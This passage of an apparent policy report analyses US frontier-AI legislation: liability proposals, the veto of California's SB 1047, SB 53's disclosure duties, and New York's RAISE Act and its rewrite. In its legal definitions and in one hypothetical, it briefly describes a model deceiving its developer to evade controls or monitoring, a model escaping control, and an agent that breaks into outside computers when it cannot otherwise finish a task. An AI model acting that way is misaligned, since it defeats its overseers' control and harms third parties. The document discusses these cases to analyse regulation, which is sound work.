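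This repairs the incentive in theory, but it gives up part of what made liability attractive. To set the $10 billion, a court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened, which is the judgement that made licensing so hard to administer. Current American law is also an obstacle. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, says that it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. SB 1047 did not change those limits.

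The method also works only if a smaller accident happens first. In another article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability copes badly with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to be preceded by such an accident. It also cannot hold a company responsible for provoking its rivals into moving faster and taking less care. A reply in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophe. The suggested remedy is to base the damages on how closely the small accident is connected to the large risk, which would demand even more of the court.

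Compulsory insurance is the other common answer. By February 2026 Weil's framework combined strict liability and punitive damages with a duty to carry insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice of a talk at Harvard College (2026). An insurer would examine a model before covering it. That could work well, but if no insurer would cover the model, the developer could not lawfully proceed, so insurers would in effect be issuing the licence. The usual precedent is nuclear power, where federal law has long combined compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry owes after an accident. But nuclear power also needs a licence, as Senator Graham reminded the 2023 hearing, so it is not an example of liability replacing permission. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise proposes both liability and licensing for the most powerful systems. Liability would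 be strict, and also joint and several, meaning that a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of those responsible.

Proving that a model caused harm would often have been harder than proving that its developer was careless, because an attacker might have used several models, a search engine and help from a knowledgeable person. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from combined software to which the model had made no material contribution. Both exclusions were sensible, and defendants would have raised them routinely. The duty to make a model's actions traceable would have helped most with models on the developer's own servers, and very little with copies that people downloaded and ran themselves.

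### Liability bills after SB 1047

In September 2025 Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which took up the liability half of the framework that Hawley and Blumenthal had published in 2023. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers, for example over an unreasonably dangerous design or a failure to warn. Individuals, the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring claims. The bill does not require a compute threshold or mass casualties, and it is better suited to a chatbot that injures one user than to a model that helps start an epidemic. The objections about bankruptcy largely do not apply to ordinary injuries, although a plaintiff still has to prove causation.

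State legislators moved away from liability for harm in later frontier AI bills. The California Legislature (2025) summarised SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and as strengthening whistleblower protections. The bill contains no general duty of reasonable care to prevent catastrophe and gives victims no new claim for compensation. Developers can be fined for failing to make required disclosures or for breaching their own published frameworks, whether or not harm results. New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, also relies mainly on published plans and incident reports.

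With SB 53, California enacted something close to the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, published plans and penalties for dishonesty. It left out the third, liability for a catastrophe that a bad plan helped cause. Anthropic had argued in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies publish weak plans while facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

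Ordinary negligence law still applies in both states, and the published plans may make negligence easier to prove. If a company broke its own safety promises, that is useful evidence of carelessness, and if its plan was much weaker than its rivals', that is some evidence. But without the factors in SB 1047, each court will have to decide how much weight to give this evidence.

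## Disclosure in place of duties: the veto, the expert report and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature passed it. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave four reasons:

- The bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, although smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Californians could gain a false sense of security.
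- It ignored how people use a model. A large model performing a basic task would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and rules for a young technology have to keep pace with it.
- It might curtail innovation that benefits the public.

The veto message contains nothing about prior restraint, the First Amendment, licensing or open models. Its closest reference to free speech is a compliment to California's "cultivation of intellectual freedom". A governor need not give every reason for a veto, so the omission doesn't prove that constitutional doubts played no part. But the prior restraint argument had little basis by then, since the final text let developers release a model without anyone's approval.

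Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Senator Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Opponents had argued since February that the federal government should handle the matter, but Newsom thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's reasons for the veto point to different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models. If the danger depends mostly on how a model is used, the law should regulate uses, as IBM had told the Senate in 2023. Only the worry about innovation calls directly for lighter duties. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, resolved his complaint about burdens and partly resolved the one about evidence. But it still selects models by computing power and takes no account of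 how people use them.

### What the experts recommended

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise the state: Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had warned that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued the final version on 17 June.

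*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) neither endorses nor opposes any bill. It starts from what an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late. The California report's solution is to adopt policies that produce evidence. Companies would publish what they know about their models, outsiders would check it, employees could speak up safely, and the state would collect reports of incidents. The report calls this approach "trust but verify".

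The expert report's main evidence that companies publish too little is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers in 2024 on what they had made public. They averaged 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for measures to reduce those risks, and 15 per cent for the effects of models once in use. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score badly, so a low score means that outsiders know little about its models, not that the models are unsafe.

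Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco to show the harm secrecy can do. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own studies confirmed it, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", wording the companies had lobbied for. Lawsuits eventually made the internal documents public and led to a 1998 settlement, under which the companies owed an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

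The oil industry is a second case. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report concludes that independent assessment could have given governments the same knowledge earlier.

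A third case concerns timing. Designers built the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. The underlying weaknesses survived because they were expensive to fix by the time the network became commercial. This case supports acting early, but it doesn't favor any particular action.

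Bommasani and colleagues take care not to equate AI companies with tobacco companies, because many AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, have published safety frameworks unprompted. But their cases support more than disclosure. Independent scientists had published the evidence on smoking, and the industry drowned them out. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude that transparency is "necessary but insufficient". Their three examples of successful regulation are all mandates: the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates pesticides through toxicity studies, California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and federal law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. They could answer that officials knew what a safe stair was, whereas nobody yet has an agreed test for a safe model. That is a fair reason to begin with disclosure, but the three examples are then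 little evidence of how well disclosure works.

The report observes that developers mostly test their own models or pay contractors to do it. Independent testers are more numerous and more varied, and have no commercial reason to be lenient. However, many companies' terms of service forbid independent testing, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection (a "safe harbour") for testing in the public interest. The report also recommends that developers disclose how much time outside testers had with a model, who paid them, and what they were free to say.

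Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reports the breach may not be protected. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk. They leave open whether to cover contractors, because wider protection adds both accountability and cost.

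The expert report's proposal for incident reporting draws on aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity, where agencies collect reports of failures and near misses to spot patterns. It recommends requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so voluntarily. The definition of an incident should be narrow at first, and agencies should be able to widen it as they learn. The report acknowledges that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where reporting is compulsory, and that officials expect the federal system for cyber incidents to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

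### From a short bill to a long one

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The early version revived SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give university researchers some of the computing power that large companies have. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May.

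The expert report came out three weeks later, and by 8 July Wiener had rewritten the bill around it. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a 16 July hearing said the bill was meant to carry out the report's recommendations. It called the bill a "light-touch approach" because the bill set no standard that the protocols had to meet.

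The committee then made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. It added yearly outside audits to check whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge this. The audits would have begun only in 2030, because few firms were yet qualified to do them. The committee also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and set the fines, which the July draft had left blank.

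Another of its amendments shows how voluntary disclosure can shape legislation. The expert report had quoted safety documents, published voluntarily, in which Google and OpenAI explained how close their models were to the companies' own danger thresholds. Committee staff noticed that the bill asked about testing procedures but not thresholds, and they used the two documents to argue that it should ask about both. By July, legislators were proposing to require every large developer to state its thresholds, say what it would do if a model reached one, and tell the Attorney General the first time that happened.

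The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The drafters cut it back over the next seven weeks to address what staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described in September as opposition concerns. The table compares the committee's version with the text of 5 September.

| | Committee version, 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $100 million | All developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
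| Who can update the definitions | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
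| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | Assessments published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Published | Not required |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| False statements about risk | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless reasonable and made in good faith |

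Some of these cuts are smaller than they look. The July fines rose in steps, from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $1 million for a knowing violation that created a serious danger. Only a repeat violation of the most serious kind could bring a $10 million fine. The September text removed the extra penalty for repeat offenders but kept the $1 million maximum for a first offence.

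The September text expanded the bill in one respect, by requiring companies with revenue below $100 million to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, as larger companies must. The July text had placed no duties on these companies, however powerful their models.

The loss of the audits mattered most, because verification was half of "trust but verify". Committee staff had argued in July that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without independent checks, comparing this to letting students grade their own exams. New York and later bills took up audits again.

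Committee staff listed the cuts for a final hearing on 11 September, where the bill passed 12 to 1. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* records that the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 the next day. LegiScan's *CA SB53* gives the same Senate count. No senator had voted against the bill in May. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes.

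### What the law requires

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four main obligations: a published framework, a report with each new model, risk assessments sent to the state, and incident reports. Which apply depends on the size of the company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

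A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

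When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report gives basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The July version of the bill would also have required large developers to disclose how much access those evaluators had, whether they were independent, and what they were forbidden to disclose, as the expert report had recommended. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years.

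A large frontier developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give the state some information about models that a company hasn't released.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public may report incidents too. The four kinds of critical safety incident are:

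- tampering with a model's weights, or gaining unauthorised access to them or stealing them, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

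A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

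The last of these is narrower than in the July version of the bill, which covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final wording leaves out models that help a human hacker, so an attack on a water system in which criminals direct a model step by step falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. Such attacks were among the central concerns of SB 1047.

The definitions also fit poorly with the advice the bill was meant to follow. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that legislators should not rely on training compute alone, because techniques change quickly and compute predicts risk poorly. They were also wary of general measures of company size, since a small company such as DeepSeek in China can build an influential model. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The report accepts revenue as a way to spare start-ups, and the committee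 adopted it for that reason. But a legislator who shared Newsom's fear of dangerous models outside the threshold would find SB 53, apart from its basic duties, narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed.

SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it sets no minimum level of safety. A company that finds such a risk can still release the model if its own framework allows it and it publishes an honest summary. The company cannot lawfully break its own framework or mislead the public about the danger.

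### A theft that hurts nobody

The final definition of an incident matters most when weights are stolen. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue. The company discovers the theft on 10 March and does not know who did it, and nobody has been hurt.

Under the July text, the company would have had to tell the Attorney General by 25 March. If it knowingly failed to do so, it could have been liable for up to $100,000, or up to $1 million if that failure created a serious danger. A yearly summary for the governor and the legislature would also have counted the theft, without naming the company.

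Under the final text, the company need not tell anyone about the theft unless it results in death or bodily injury, because only then does it count as a critical safety incident. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk. The company could have good reason to believe that the thieves were about to use the model to make a weapon and still have no duty under this law to warn the police.

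If somebody uses the stolen copy to injure a person in June, the theft becomes reportable, and the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. But the copy is running on someone else's machines, so the company has no records of what it does and may never connect the injury with its model.

Other parts of the law still apply. The company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and if the intruder got in because the company skipped a safeguard it had promised, the company has broken the law. If it publicly denied the theft, it would probably have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law would protect an employee responsible for such risks who reported the theft to the Attorney General, if the theft created a specific and substantial danger. If no such employee came forward, the state would have no obvious way to learn of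 the theft.

The July definition was arguably too broad. It covered all "unauthorized access" to the weights of any of the company's foundation models, so an engineer who opened the wrong folder might have triggered a report, as might the theft of a small, harmless model. The drafters could have limited the duty to copies of frontier models that leave the company. Instead they tied it to injury, so the bill no longer required a report when it would be most useful, while the police might still recover the file. A thief can run the model without any safeguards the company puts on its own servers.

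### Evidence for later rules, or untouched risk

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it will help legislators write better laws later. In 2024 Anthropic told the legislature that nobody knew which precautions worked, and state officials knew less than the companies did. Published frameworks let researchers, rivals and legislators compare what companies do. The threshold amendment of July 2025 is a small example. Bommasani and colleagues add that publication starts a "race to the top", because a company with weak practices will attract scrutiny. They offer no measured case of this among AI developers, and they concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure.

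Critics reply that disclosing a risk does not remove it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they call "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness in place of real change. They propose that journalists, researchers and officials act on what companies publish, ideally under a concrete plan. SB 53 contains no such plan. The Department of Technology advises each year on which companies and models the law should cover, but not on what the law should require of them.

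The law turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, so the criticism that it leaves risk untouched goes a little too far. Before 2026, a company that abandoned its safety policy during a product launch risked only bad publicity. Now it can be fined. But the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a commitment to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to violate than a commitment to stop work at a stated test score. The July audit requirement would have addressed this directly by making the auditor list every passage that was too vague to check. Without an auditor, vague wording gives a company some legal protection. A company may also lawfully weaken a framework that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

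SB 53 should produce plenty of evidence about developers' plans, since every large developer must describe its own, but it will produce much less about failures. Incident reporting in aviation is valuable largely because it covers near misses, which reveal a fault before anyone dies. SB 53 requires reports mostly after somebody has been hurt. The exception is deception by a model, which a company would have to report before any harm occurred, so this category may prove the most informative.

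The expert report partly supports the drafters' choice. It recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports did not bury the important ones, but also reviewing the definition often and letting officials widen it. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services widen it, so a wider definition will need another act of the legislature.

The dispute is partly about how quickly the dangers will arrive. If AI models cause a series of small harms before a large one, incident reports will give legislators time to respond, and disclosure is a sensible first step. If the first serious event is a catastrophe, the report will reach the Office of Emergency Services up to 15 days later. Newsom's own veto message said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. By that standard, the frameworks and risk assessments are the valuable part of the law, and the incident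 reports, as finally defined, add little.

### The record since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most visible requirements are that large developers keep safety frameworks on their websites and that reports accompany new models. It is unclear how much of this disclosure the law caused, because many companies had published safety frameworks before it existed, and a developer can meet the reporting duty with the model card or system card it would have issued anyway. Since January, however, a company can be penalised for breaking its framework, and a large developer without one is breaking the law.

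Incident reports are much harder for the public to track because the legislature exempted them from the California Public Records Act, along with whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General and the summaries on internal use. On the default schedule, each large developer would have owed the state three of those summaries by the end of September 2026, but nobody outside the government can request them. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each publish anonymized, aggregated figures every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The law covers so few companies that even an anonymous account of one incident might identify the developer, which gives officials a reason to say little.

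The Attorney General enforces the law and has to seek any fine in a civil action. To sue a company for breaking its published framework, the state would first have to learn of the breach. Without auditors, that information will come mainly from employees, outside researchers who test released models, or the companies' own reports. The September cuts made employees a weaker source, because SB 53 no longer protects engineers who report a danger if their jobs have nothing to do with safety, but California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report a violation of the law.

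## New York's RAISE Act: a ban on unsafe release, passed and then removed

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which banned large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Less than four weeks later, Senator Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewritten act does not include the ban.

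### The bill as introduced

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the Assembly version to 5 March 2025. The Senate version, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), followed on 27 March with the same provisions.

Like SB 1047, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. A compute threshold alone would miss such models, because distillation can take little compute. The bill's duties applied to any company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

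Before deploying a model, the company had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, with little human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The company could not deploy a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

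Much of the rest of the March bill would have helped the state find out whether companies obeyed. Each year, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents would have reported on the company's compliance, and the company would have had to publish the report. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. California's expert report also identified the lack of protection in such cases as a gap.

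The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 5 per cent of the company's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15 per cent for a later violation. The state could also seek an injunction. Neither remedy required that anyone had been hurt, so New York's sponsors had restored the pre-harm fines that California's legislators gave up in August 2024.

### Two rewrites in June

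BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *NY S06953*, dates the two later versions of the Senate bill to 3 June and 10 June. In the 3 June version, the New York State Senate replaced the percentage fines with fixed caps of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. That raised the first-offence cap for companies that had spent less than $200 million on training and lowered it for those that had spent more. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced a maximum of $10 million for a first offence instead of $50 million. The Senate kept the audit and the whistleblower protections.

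The New York State Senate text of 10 June dropped the audit and the section on employees that were in the bill a week earlier. It also no longer requires a protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company has followed it. Both chambers passed this version on 12 June.

The bill's successive texts include a third-party audit requirement from the first version in March until 10 June, two days before the vote. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, a news report on the vote, still lists audits among the bill's demands. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) correctly notes that the final act omits the audits of earlier drafts, but a reader could take this to mean that the governor removed them in December.

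The 10 June text also narrowed the ban by changing the definition of critical harm. Under the March text, a harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The June text counted such a harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. This change mattered a good deal because most weapons scenarios involve a human attacker. It would have helped publishers of open models most, because they could argue that no design available to them would have stopped a determined person from removing the safeguards.

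### Unlawful, but with nobody to ask

Suppose a company finishes an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. In tests, when the agent can't complete a task any other way, it breaks into outside computers in one run out of 500, and the engineers can't lower the rate. The managers think this is tolerable and want to release the agent.

Under a licence like the one in *Certified Safe*, they would have to convince the agency's board and wait for its answer, whereas they could release the agent the same afternoon under the bill that New York passed. If the Attorney General disagreed, the state would have to sue and prove that occasional break-ins created an unreasonable risk of a disaster on the scale the bill defined. Proving that such a risk existed would be hard on this evidence, since most break-ins cause far less than $1 billion of damage. But if the court agreed with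 the state, it could fine the company up to $10 million and order it to withdraw the agent, even though the agent had harmed nobody.

Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, the company publishes a summary of its test results and releases the agent. The state can act if the summary is false or if the company has broken its own framework, but it cannot object to the release itself. Under the New York bill, a company that reported its results honestly could still have been liable for an unsafe release, and its report might have been the state's best evidence.

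The ban therefore let the state sue over a release but did not require companies to get approval first. Its practical weakness was the state's limited access to information. A company had to publish its protocol, which described its plans, but could keep its test results private. The Attorney General could demand a nearly unredacted protocol but had no equivalent right to the results, though the state could presumably have obtained them once it sued. Without auditors or protected whistleblowers, officials might not have heard about the one run in 500 until someone complained of a break-in.

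New York's ban was stricter than the one in the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed, because it allowed fines before any harm occurred. It also covered more than public release, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to develop or evaluate that same model. Read literally, a company that used a dangerous model only internally to help build its next one would have deployed it.

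The prior restraint objection is weak against the ban itself, because the developer does not need permission to release a model, but it is stronger against the injunction. The restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* was a court order, and a judge who regarded a model as speech might well refuse to block its release based on a forecast of harm. A fine imposed after release would be easier to defend.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. A court would have decided that, but the bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so companies would have had to guess the Attorney General's view until courts had ruled on a few cases. SB 1047 at least gave courts four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

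*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025) quotes Gounardes defending the bill by asking whether a parent would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. Unlike a seatbelt law, which names the part the manufacturer has to fit, the ban named only the outcome to avoid, and that was roughly the governor's complaint.

### Signing a bill in order to change it

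A governor of New York can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors usually get around this with chapter amendments. The governor's staff tell the sponsors what they want changed, and if the two sides agree, the governor signs the bill unchanged and records the agreement in a memorandum. The legislature then passes a second bill with the changes in its next session, and the governor signs that too. Sponsors accept this because the alternative is often a veto. The agreement is political, and a court could not make the legislature pass the second bill.

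LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* lists the RAISE Act as enrolled, ready to go to the governor, only on 9 December, almost six months after the legislature passed it. Press reports that month described Governor Hochul's proposed replacement text as nearly identical to California's SB 53. On 19 December she signed the text passed in June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to clarifications.

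The complaint about specificity fits the June text, which relied on "appropriate safeguards", "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" without explaining any of them. A supporter could answer that negligence law has always used such terms. Hochul and the legislature removed the ban, though the legislature could have made it more specific, for example by adding factors for a court to weigh, as California did in 2024.

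The sponsors nevertheless presented the signing as a victory won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Lawyers were already analysing the agreed amendments instead of the text the governor had signed, as Cybersecurity Law Report did in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

Lawmakers introduced the Assembly's amending bill a day before the 2026 session opened, and Gounardes introduced its Senate counterpart, S8828, on 8 January. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March. The act she had signed in December was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so on the face of the two texts, New York had a ban on unsafe release for eight days. The ban is unlikely to have changed any company's plans, because everyone concerned expected its repeal.

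### The passed and amended texts

The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the entire June text and replaces it with a new article. The new article's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident closely follow those in SB 53.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
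| Distilled models | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
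| Highest fines, first and later violations | 5 and 15 per cent of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available | Available | Not mentioned |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General and the emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

All that remains of the ban is a statement in the legislature's opening findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", which imposes no duty. Under the amended act, a company may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and the company describes the danger honestly. The definition of "deploy" is also narrower, covering only making a model available to others. For internal use, the act adopts SB 53's rules.

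The amended act requires more disclosure than the June bill did. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. In the case of the agent that breaks into computers, the public would probably learn about the problem on the day of release, which might not have happened under the June text. But the Attorney General could no longer argue that the problem made the release unlawful.

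The maximum fines fell by 90%. For a company just at the $500 million revenue threshold, the new maximum for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. Later violations are capped at $3 million, three times the California maximum of $1 million per violation reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. Smaller ones have basic reporting duties, as in California, but the act sets no fine for breaching those duties.

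Every version of the act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it now applies to far fewer events. Suppose a customer finds that the company's released agent has broken into a supplier's network. The June list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", so the company would have had three days to report the break-in if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, the company must report it only if it caused death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, or if the agent deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An ordinary intrusion meets none of these conditions. Like California's list, the amended one excludes most near misses as well as trivial incidents.

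### What New York kept beyond California's law

MultiState reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions from the June bill. The clearest example is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days for most incidents in California. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

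The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office receives reports, writes rules and charges large developers for its running costs. It is quite similar to the Frontier Model Division that California's legislators cut from SB 1047. The New York office is weaker in one respect, because it has no general safety standard to interpret, but it can add reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency.

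That power may be the most important difference from SB 53, because California's Office of Emergency Services cannot widen its own definition of an incident. The New York office could try to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt. Developers might then argue in court that the legislature deliberately limited such reports to thefts that cause injury, and the act's wording does not clearly settle that dispute.

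The amended act also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The June bill made no such filing a condition of doing business. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act provides for no approval, and the statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty and its unpaid share of the office's costs.

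The rewrite met half of the Reason Foundation's objection to executive power by removing the undefined standard that the Attorney General would have enforced. It made the other half worse by letting an agency that the legislature does not run add to companies' duties by regulation.

Unlike California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, the amended RAISE Act doesn't mention them. A later bill in the New York State Senate would revive the idea of outside checks by having independent verifiers report on large developers.

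In the summer of 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) described the amended text as final. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. The office's first annual report is due from the beginning of 2028, with anonymised figures on incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

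## Audits, stop orders and permits: controls dropped by 2025 and proposed again in 2026

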